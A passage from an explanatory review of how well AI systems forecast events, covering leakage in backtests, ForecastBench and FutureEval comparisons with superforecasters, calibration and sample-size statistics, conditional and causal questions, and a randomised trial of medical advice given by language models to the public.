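Even a model that obeyed the instruction to ignore later events would have an advantage in a backtest. Its training data include the speeches, policy papers and commentary that led up to November 2008, but nothing similar for the months after its own release. Eliseev and Seleznev call this "context bias". Their second test let models use everything they knew up to the real date, and the forecasts again differed from those for 2030. Models cited the pandemic when forecasting from May 2021, for example. One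 Qwen3 forecast from August 2008 also leaked future information by citing the fall in oil prices later that year. A model may therefore do well in a backtest but worse on current events, even if it never uses information from the future.

### How question type and added news affect forecasts

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared forecasts on different subjects, with and without news articles. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction sites, discarded trivial ones such as daily coin flips, and tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 of the rest, 25 in each of six categories. In the news condition, each question came with up to ten extracts from articles that predated its posting. The search returned some later articles despite a date limit, and they removed these.

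The table shows the average accuracy of the four models and the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5.

| Category | Accuracy, no news | Accuracy, with news | GPT-5's ECE, no news | GPT-5's ECE, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
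| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.20 | 0.14 |

News improved forecasts in finance and sports but worsened them in entertainment and technology. In one case, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index was unlikely to be above 6,050 on 13 June, then reversed its forecast after reading about record highs. In another, a model wrongly predicted that tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, after reading headlines that they were likely to reach that level. In a third, the question was when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme. Most of the articles were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about the show instead.

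These results are rough, because a single question is worth four percentage points of a model's accuracy in a category. High accuracy on geopolitics may require little insight if most of the questions ask about dramatic events that rarely happen. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall in any category when it received news, so newer models may be less easily misled by it. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the January to July period the questions cover, so its release date does not rule out leakage.

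The calibration figures are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. With 25 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance. The prompt also asked for a yes-or-no answer and a "confidence", which the scoring treated as the probability of "yes". Some models seem to have given their confidence in their answer instead. GPT-4.1 got 88% of geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34 if every stated probability agrees with its answer. GPT-5's scores don't have this inconsistency.

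### How ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters

A live contest avoids most leakage because nobody knows the outcomes yet. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and more often require judgement about one-off events.

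Forecasters on ForecastBench answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions, all from one round in July 2024, while some AI entries have about 3,000 from many rounds. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes the method using the benchmark's published code. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster who gave 40% has a Brier score of 0.36 and an adjusted score of 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. A negative adjusted score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

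The leaderboard converts the average adjusted score, *A*, to an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*))

where *C* is the average difficulty of all the market questions. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769 and the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, which gives them an index of 75.6.

The index can change even when the forecasts do not, so only scores from the same date can be meaningfully compared. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 that the superforecasters led the best AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. The superforecasters' score later fell to 75.6 entirely because *C* rose as more questions resolved.

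In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not find a statistically significant difference, but that does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

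Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute notes that AI systems may have an advantage on these questions, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened.

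### Objections to the human comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute agrees that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time. The age of the forecasts matters only if the difficulty adjustment fails to make old and new questions comparable. Dominus tested whether it could fail because of a difference in how many questions had uncertain prices. Correcting for that difference changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Market prices may also have become more accurate since 2024. If so, beating them by the same margin now takes more skill, and the adjustment favours the humans.

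Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. But the benchmark compares AI systems with the superforecasters' median answer, which is usually more accurate than a typical superforecaster's. A reader made this point in response to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, arguing that the comparison was unfair to single models. It is less unfair to Cassi's system, which combines several models. Neither side has measured how much discussion would have improved the human median.

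Another complaint is that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This affects what we can infer from the ranking about harder judgements, but it does not by itself make the comparison unfair, since the humans also answered both kinds of question.

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results appear to be public as of early December, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison on 19 November.

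### Whether the systems copy market prices

ForecastBench includes a recent market price with each market question, so a model can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some cited them in their reasons.

The table compares scores on market questions in August 2026, using figures from Dominus. The first two rows show medians for models that ForecastBench ran itself.

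| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. When they were given it, they still did worse than they would have by copying it exactly. A hospital forecasting its own admissions has no market price to give the model, so the results without the price (first row) may be a better guide to what an ordinary model can add there, although these runs include older models.

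Dominus also tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score slightly worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the older price, and 239 scored no better than the newer one. The newer price is still a fair standard for a system with live web search, since it could have looked that price up.

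Before the correction, two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), beat the market. Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results, but argues for testing these two without the correction because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters than for Cassi's system, which had been singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. Its luck on those questions may have helped select it.

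A forecast close to the market price does not prove that a system copied it. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would give a similar figure. Entrants also do not publish their prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a system is given the price, finds it by searching, or reaches a similar answer independently.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times backtest of forecasts about American interest rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a little over 90%. The cut happened, but one success is weak evidence because events with a 92% chance usually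 occur, and a 92% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when they do.

Trading is a more direct test, because a system that only copies market prices cannot profit from them. *Pitfalls* recommends live trading with detailed reporting of results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) repeats a company founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. It is hard to draw conclusions from such stories without knowing how many similar systems lost money.

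### FutureEval and its fresh professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a contest called FutureEval that collects new human forecasts each time it compares people with AI. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the January to April 2026 contest, in which 173 automated forecasters, or bots, answered 297 scored questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

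The main comparison is between the combined forecasts of the ten professionals and those of a team of ten bots. Metaculus chose the bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not decide who joined the team. For a yes-or-no question where the answer is "yes", the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

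If the professionals assigned a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots assigned it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they assigned it about 59.3%.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
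| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The interval for that result is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The professionals' leads in 2026 were not statistically significant, and neither was the change between spring and summer. The big improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The intervals still allow for a modest lead for either side.

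Individual rankings favour the professionals more. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Results also varied by type of question. In spring, the bot team averaged −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, of which there were only nine, but +3.47 on numerical questions. The contest software rejects extremely poor numerical forecasts, which protects bots from some of their worst errors. The website also prevents people from entering such forecasts.

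Two of the objections to ForecastBench do not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals forecast the same events as the bots at about the same time and could work with one another. *Not So Fast* praised Metaculus for keeping its human forecasts fresh and noted that its professionals had led by a large margin. The professionals' large lead held in the results up to mid-2025, but Metaculus published its spring 2026 analysis after that article appeared.

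The contest does not show whether bots can forecast without help from other people's predictions. Bots could not see the professionals' answers, but some questions also appeared on Metaculus's main site, and a bot with web search might find a crowd forecast or market price for the same event. Professionals can look for these too, so the comparison is fair, but it reveals little about questions that nobody else has forecast, such as whether a particular hospital will have a surge in patients. The questions also resolved within a few months, so the contest does not test long-range forecasting.

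Choosing the bot team using separate questions does not fully remove luck, either. *Pitfalls* explains that many outcomes in the same period can depend on one event. Before an election, a system could assume that one party will win and make all its other forecasts accordingly. If the guess is right, the system will outscore a well-calibrated rival on many questions. FutureEval's selection questions and shared questions come from the same months, so one lucky guess could help a bot join the team and then score well on it. Good results in several separate periods would be stronger evidence, and the bot team has now come close to the professionals in two periods.

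### Single models, search systems and teams

The best results in these contests come from systems built around language models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyzes their reasoning and produces a final answer. These results do not apply to a chatbot asked directly for a probability.

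Metaculus runs 65 simple bots in FutureEval for comparison. Most search the web once, use a prompt of about 30 lines and combine five forecasts from one model. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that other developers have become better at building systems around models, but newer models may explain part of the gap. The best simple bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

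Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. For GPT-5.1, the average score against Metaculus's other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

Small teams of bots did better than either the best bot alone or larger teams. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An organisation that wants to average several forecasts should therefore first find out which forecasters are good.

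Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Results from the Metaculus Cup, a public contest, are mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026. But it was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which puts it in the lower half of the serious competitors. Specialised systems did better in the summer contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, before the contest had ended. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies.

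### Training models to forecast

Developers can also train models on forecasting questions. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026, combines commercial models with ones it has trained itself. It has not shown how much of its score comes from the training.

Training on past questions creates a new kind of leak. If a model learns who won an election and then practises forecasting the earlier primary in the winner's party, it can infer the answer from the election result. The model may then seem to be getting better at forecasting when it is only learning what happened.

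Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but it means that by the time the model reaches a question from June, it has already learned the outcomes of events in May. The model therefore practises forecasting only a short time ahead, even if the question was originally about an event a year away. *Pitfalls* calls for methods that would improve forecasting while discouraging a model from memorising events, but does not supply one.

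A test on events that happened after training ended can still show whether the forecasts have improved. Consistency is also worth checking, because training the small Qwen model described earlier improved it in some respects and worsened it in others.

### Calibration behind the rankings

The scores in the July report on ForecastBench and in Metaculus's spring analysis reward calibration and discrimination together, so two systems with the same score could have different weaknesses. A user cannot tell from a contest ranking whether events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and neither publication gives calibration figures.

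Calibration alone would not be a good basis for a ranking either. *Pitfalls* gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the winner. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five favourites wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster is less well calibrated. But the second forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, because they gave the winner a higher probability.

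ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, so researchers can calculate calibration from them and show it beside the ranking. They would need to report it separately for different probability levels, because half of the market questions have prices near 0% or 100%, and a system could look well calibrated on average by getting these easy cases right. A hospital that opens extra beds when the chance of a surge passes 20%, for example, needs to know how often events happen when the system gives them a 15% or 25% chance.

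## Long horizons, conditional questions and operational forecasts

Most contest questions settle within a few months, but many decisions depend on later events. A hospital considering a new ward needs to know roughly how many patients will come in five or ten years, and how much the ward would help. Contest rankings are weak evidence that a system can answer either question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, ForecastBench includes distant questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, but a new system appears on the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submission and on the main one after 50. Its first ranking therefore depends on questions that settled quickly.

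### How accuracy changes with the forecast horizon

Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens, because less of the relevant evidence exists yet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured this on live prediction market questions, with lead times starting at under three hours. Both the models and the market became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market price at the longer lead times, but market prices reflected breaking news faster and were the most accurate close to the outcome.

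*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) compared two ways of forecasting from the same evidence at horizons of 7, 30 and 60 days. In the usual method, a model reads all the evidence in one prompt and gives a forecast. In the new method, the model rates each piece of evidence separately, and a fixed formula combines the ratings with a starting probability. With GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks, the new method's advantage grew with the horizon. The usual method was more overconfident than the new one by 13.3 percentage points at 7 days and by 23.3 points at 60 days, apparently because the model kept committing to one answer as the evidence got weaker.

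These figures are differences between the methods, so a user cannot learn from them how accurate either one was at 60 days. It is also unclear what "horizon" means for some of the 60 tasks, because they are adapted from factual puzzles that have no future date on which the answer becomes known. Such tasks make up 190 of the 347 in the full benchmark.

A test with simulated worlds gives clearer results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) ran three computer simulations up to a chosen moment, saved them, and gave 24 language models a written report on the situation. It then replayed each simulation 1,000 times from the saved point with different random events. If a city has a flood in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the true chance is about 30%. The excess Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, which is the part of the Brier score that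 a better forecaster could avoid. A similar score for numerical forecasts applies the Brier score at every possible threshold (more than 10 patients, more than 11, and so on) and adds the results.

On numerical questions, this avoidable error grew with the horizon. In Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity, it rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. In FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, it more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. The models could not have avoided all of this error, because they had only a report, while the replays started from the complete saved game.

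The models' ranges were also much too narrow or in the wrong place. In FreeCiv, ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results may understate what they can do, since higher settings improved forecasts in the Metaculus contest.

There is little evidence on how well models predict several years ahead. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how individual Americans answered a survey in 2019 from their answers in earlier rounds, the latest in 2011. The study covered open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at most simulations of opinions and behaviour, but accuracy on this eight-year task improved more slowly with size.

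### Why long-range calibration is hard to establish

Suppose a model has given a 70% chance to each of *n* events. If it is perfectly calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the share that happen will differ from 70% by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3/*n*)

For 200 forecasts, this is about 3 percentage points. If only half of the events happened, the model would almost certainly be overconfident.

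Now suppose the 200 forecasts are for surges at 20 hospitals in each of ten winters, and each winter's flu wave causes a surge at all 20 or none. This leaves only ten independent cases, and the standard error is about 14 points. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, surges would occur in five or fewer of the ten winters about 15% of the time, so an observed rate of 50% would be weak evidence against its calibration.

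Outcomes do not need to be identical for this to matter. If the average correlation between pairs of outcomes is *r*, the forecasts contain as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. An average correlation of just 0.095 is enough to reduce 200 forecasts to ten. Evidence can overlap in the same way as outcomes. Chen and colleagues group articles that repeat the same report and keep only one from each group. When they left out this step, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.088 to 0.158.

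Contest samples can be small even before any such correction. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' 57 market questions on ForecastBench count as much towards their overall score as their 521 dataset questions. If a forecaster had given 70% to all 57 events and the outcomes were independent, the standard error of the observed frequency would be 6 percentage points.

Longer horizons make it slower to collect independent cases. Collecting ten winters of cases takes ten years, and by then the hospital will be using a different model. Backtests are quicker, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. Testing human forecasters involves the same wait. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament, defers the question of how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years until the forecasts for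 2030 resolve.

Replayable simulations avoid the wait and make it possible to test forecasts of rare events. Lee and colleagues asked 940 questions about Micropolis events with a true chance of 5% or less. The true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation was inevitable, because a forecaster without perfect information will mostly err upwards on questions chosen for their low probabilities. Even so, eight of the 24 models did worse than a simple rule that used the frequency of similar events in other cities.

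### "What if it happens?" and "What if we do it?"

A hospital manager may want to know whether opening extra beds prevents overcrowding. Suppose the records for 100 winter weekends are as follows.

| Conditions | Weekends | Overcrowded |
|---|---|---|
| Flu wave, extra beds open | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Flu wave, no extra beds | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| No flu wave, extra beds open | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| No flu wave, no extra beds | 40 | 8 (20%) |

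The hospital was overcrowded on 25 of the 50 weekends with extra beds (50%) and on 16 of the 50 without them (32%). Someone who learns only that the beds are open should expect more overcrowding, because managers usually open them during a flu wave. But the beds reduced overcrowding both during flu waves and at other times.

To estimate the effect of opening the beds, the manager should keep the chance of a flu wave the same in both cases:

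- always open the beds: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%
- never open the beds: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

If flu is the only relevant difference between the weekends, opening the beds lowers the risk by 15 points. The first comparison answers a conditional question ("what if the beds are open?") and the second answers a causal one ("what if we open them?"). A manager who asks the causal question but gets the answer to the conditional one would receive the wrong recommendation, even if the model's probability were perfectly calibrated.

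In Alexander's political example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues, so a Democratic victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. Researchers whom Alexander interviewed suggested asking an AI for a separate forecast for every combination of relevant conditions, then comparing forecasts that differ only in the condition of interest, as in the calculation for the beds. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but manageable for a model. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works. The method fails if it omits a condition that matters, such as the flu wave.

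Some commercial tools already separate the two questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes one function for events outside the user's control and another for choices such as which vendor to hire. The guide says that if the forecasts with and without a condition are nearly the same, the condition does not affect the outcome, but the model may instead have failed to work out what the condition implies.

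### Tests of conditional forecasts

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Researchers expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters. Researchers cannot use real events to settle causal questions, because nobody can observe what would have happened after the other choice. The institute therefore planned to use FreeCiv, where researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing.

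Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, published results in November 2026. They used the strategy game FreeCiv to test conditional questions. Each model estimated the probability of an event, was told one true fact about what happened later in the game, and then estimated the probability again. The correct answer for the second estimate was how often the event occurred in replays where that fact was also true.

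Learning the fact did not make the forecasts more accurate on average, and only seven of the 24 models improved overall. Where the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. The average excess Brier score after the update was 0.119, whereas a forecaster who knew the event's true overall probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from poor forecasts of the game itself, so the result is only weak evidence about how well models handle conditions on subjects they understand better.

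For causal questions, the researchers used Starsim, a disease simulator. Each model read about an outbreak in a region of 5,000 people and forecast the number of new infections over the next 20 and 40 days. It then repeated the forecast after being told that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. The researchers replayed the outbreak with and without the vaccine to get the true outcomes.

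All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This is an easy test, because a model could pass it just by knowing that vaccines reduce infections. Average error was highest at 25% coverage (1.08 on a scaled score) and lowest at 90% (0.34), compared with 2.86 for the forecast that ignored the vaccine. A partly vaccinated region is harder to forecast than one where the outbreak nearly stops. The prompt also stated the intervention directly, so the models, unlike the hospital manager, did not have to separate cause from coincidence in past records.

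### Forecasts of AI progress

Some decisions depend on changes with no close precedent, for which past frequencies are a poor guide. AI progress is a well-documented example. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated progress, predicting that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

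The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar error. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

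Some forecasts were about right, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right for most of the benchmarks related to AI research. The respondents were mostly close to the field and were forecasting only about a year ahead. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

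These misses are correlated, since someone who underestimates the pace of AI research will be wrong about mathematics, programming and company revenue together. The repeated errors over several years that Alexander describes are stronger evidence.

Extending past trends would have worked better for AI capabilities. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people forecast them well by taking steady exponential growth seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. The same people did worse on politics and culture, which often had no such trend to extend. But exponential growth can stop suddenly, as it does in epidemics, so a forecaster has to judge which trends will last.

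### Epidemics, prices and other operational series

Organisations have long used statistical models to forecast quantities such as infections and prices, so a language model is useful for this work only if it improves on them or adds to them. For outbreaks without a vaccine, the Starsim test included a comparison with the standard method, an SIR model, which uses equations to track how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered.

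| Forecast of new infections, 20 and 40 days ahead | Average error (scaled score) | Language models that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Average change seen in the other simulated regions | 1.68 | 19 of 24 |
| SIR model | 0.414 | 7 of 24 |

The SIR model used only information in the report given to the language models, so they could have matched it. The seven language models that beat it were mostly among the most capable. A language model that can run code could also calculate the SIR forecast itself. However, SIR equations probably fit a simulated outbreak better than a real one, in which people change their behaviour and many cases go unreported.

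*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on real data. The models received a series of past figures, usually without being told what the figures measured, and forecast five percentiles of a future value. The table shows how forecast quality correlated with general capability, as measured by an index of benchmark results. A negative number means more capable models tended to make worse forecasts.

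| Data | Horizon | Correlation, figures unlabelled | Effect of naming the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | Became positive |
| House prices, 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | Became positive |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | No change |
| Measles, US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | Not reported |
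| Measles, US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | Moved close to zero |
| Influenza, 10 US regions | Several, combined | +0.14 (not significant) | Not reported |

More capable models were quicker to recognise exponential growth and extended it further, so they made larger errors when the growth stopped. In one case, when forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned in its reasoning that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. It followed the trend anyway, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high. When asked directly about the hyperinflations, models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests, so a lack of knowledge was not the main problem.

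Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation data because the trends had broken. This choice penalises any forecaster who expects growth to continue. The measles data are fairer, since they include every season with enough records. The correlations also compare language models only with one another, so they do not show whether any model would beat the usual statistical forecast.

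The reversal may not be general either. An early version of the FreeCiv test also showed more capable models doing worse at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42. In the November version, which used 1,000 replays of each game, more capable models did better on numerical questions at every horizon, as they did in the Starsim outbreaks, where the report described the disease. Giving a model context for the figures, as a hospital normally would, seems to help, although it did not help with hyperinflation.

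Lee and colleagues used the same measles data and found that forecasts at 20 weeks were usually too low. The number of cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, when it should have done so 25% of the time. Merrill and colleagues instead blame forecasts that were too high. These findings can both be true, because Lee and colleagues measured how often forecasts were wrong, while Merrill and colleagues' measure also counts by how much.

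Merrill and colleagues score a 90th-percentile forecast by adding 0.9 penalty points for each case by which the actual count exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each case by which it falls short. Suppose forecasts are 100 cases too low in nine seasons and 10,000 too high in the tenth. The nine low forecasts add 810 penalty points, and the high one adds 1,000. A hospital that used these forecasts would run short of beds in most seasons and leave many empty in one.

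Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. If a hospital asks only whether admissions will exceed 100, a forecast of 150 and a forecast of 15,000 give the same answer. In the early FreeCiv test, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions and worse on numerical ones about the same games. Most of the contest results for language models come from questions with a few fixed answers, so those results are not a good guide to how well a model would forecast the number of admissions.

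A language model can also start from a simple statistical forecast. Chen and colleagues tested a method that takes its starting probability from recent figures where a reliable series exists, such as a share price. Without a starting probability, the method's ECE was 0.213, worse than the 0.184 of the usual single prompt. Adding the same starting probability to the single prompt lowered its ECE to 0.151. Most of these tasks were multiple-choice questions, so the gain could differ for operational figures.

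None of these studies covers hospital admissions or electricity demand, but a hospital can run its own comparison. Each week, it could ask a model for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of next week's admissions, and also record a simple forecast based on recent weeks and the same week in earlier years. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 of 50 weekly outcomes (80%) should fall between its 10th and 90th percentiles. The standard error of that share would be about 6 percentage points if the weeks were independent, and larger if a single flu wave affected many of them.

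## Trials with the people who use the advice

A well-calibrated forecast of next week's admissions does not help a hospital if its manager misreads or ignores it. The quality of the final decision depends on the person as well as the model:

*P*(right decision) = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Here *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* is how often the person decides correctly when the model is right, and *r* is how often the person decides correctly when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, but doctors decide correctly in 70% of the cases where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. They make the right decision 64% of the time. A second model is right only 80% of the time, but its explanations are better, so *f* is 95% and *r* is 30%. Doctors who use it make the right decision 82% of the time.

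Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Tests on written cases usually measure neither. Even NOHARM, which uses real questions from doctors, assumes that the doctor follows the advice exactly, which amounts to setting *f* to 1 and *r* to 0. The model's accuracy, *a*, can also change in use, because the model then relies on what the person tells it.

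### Volunteers in the role of patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study led from Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Its participants, 1,298 adults in the UK, imagined themselves in medical situations, such as being a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

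Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 cases between August and October 2024.

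The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

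Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 33% and 46%.

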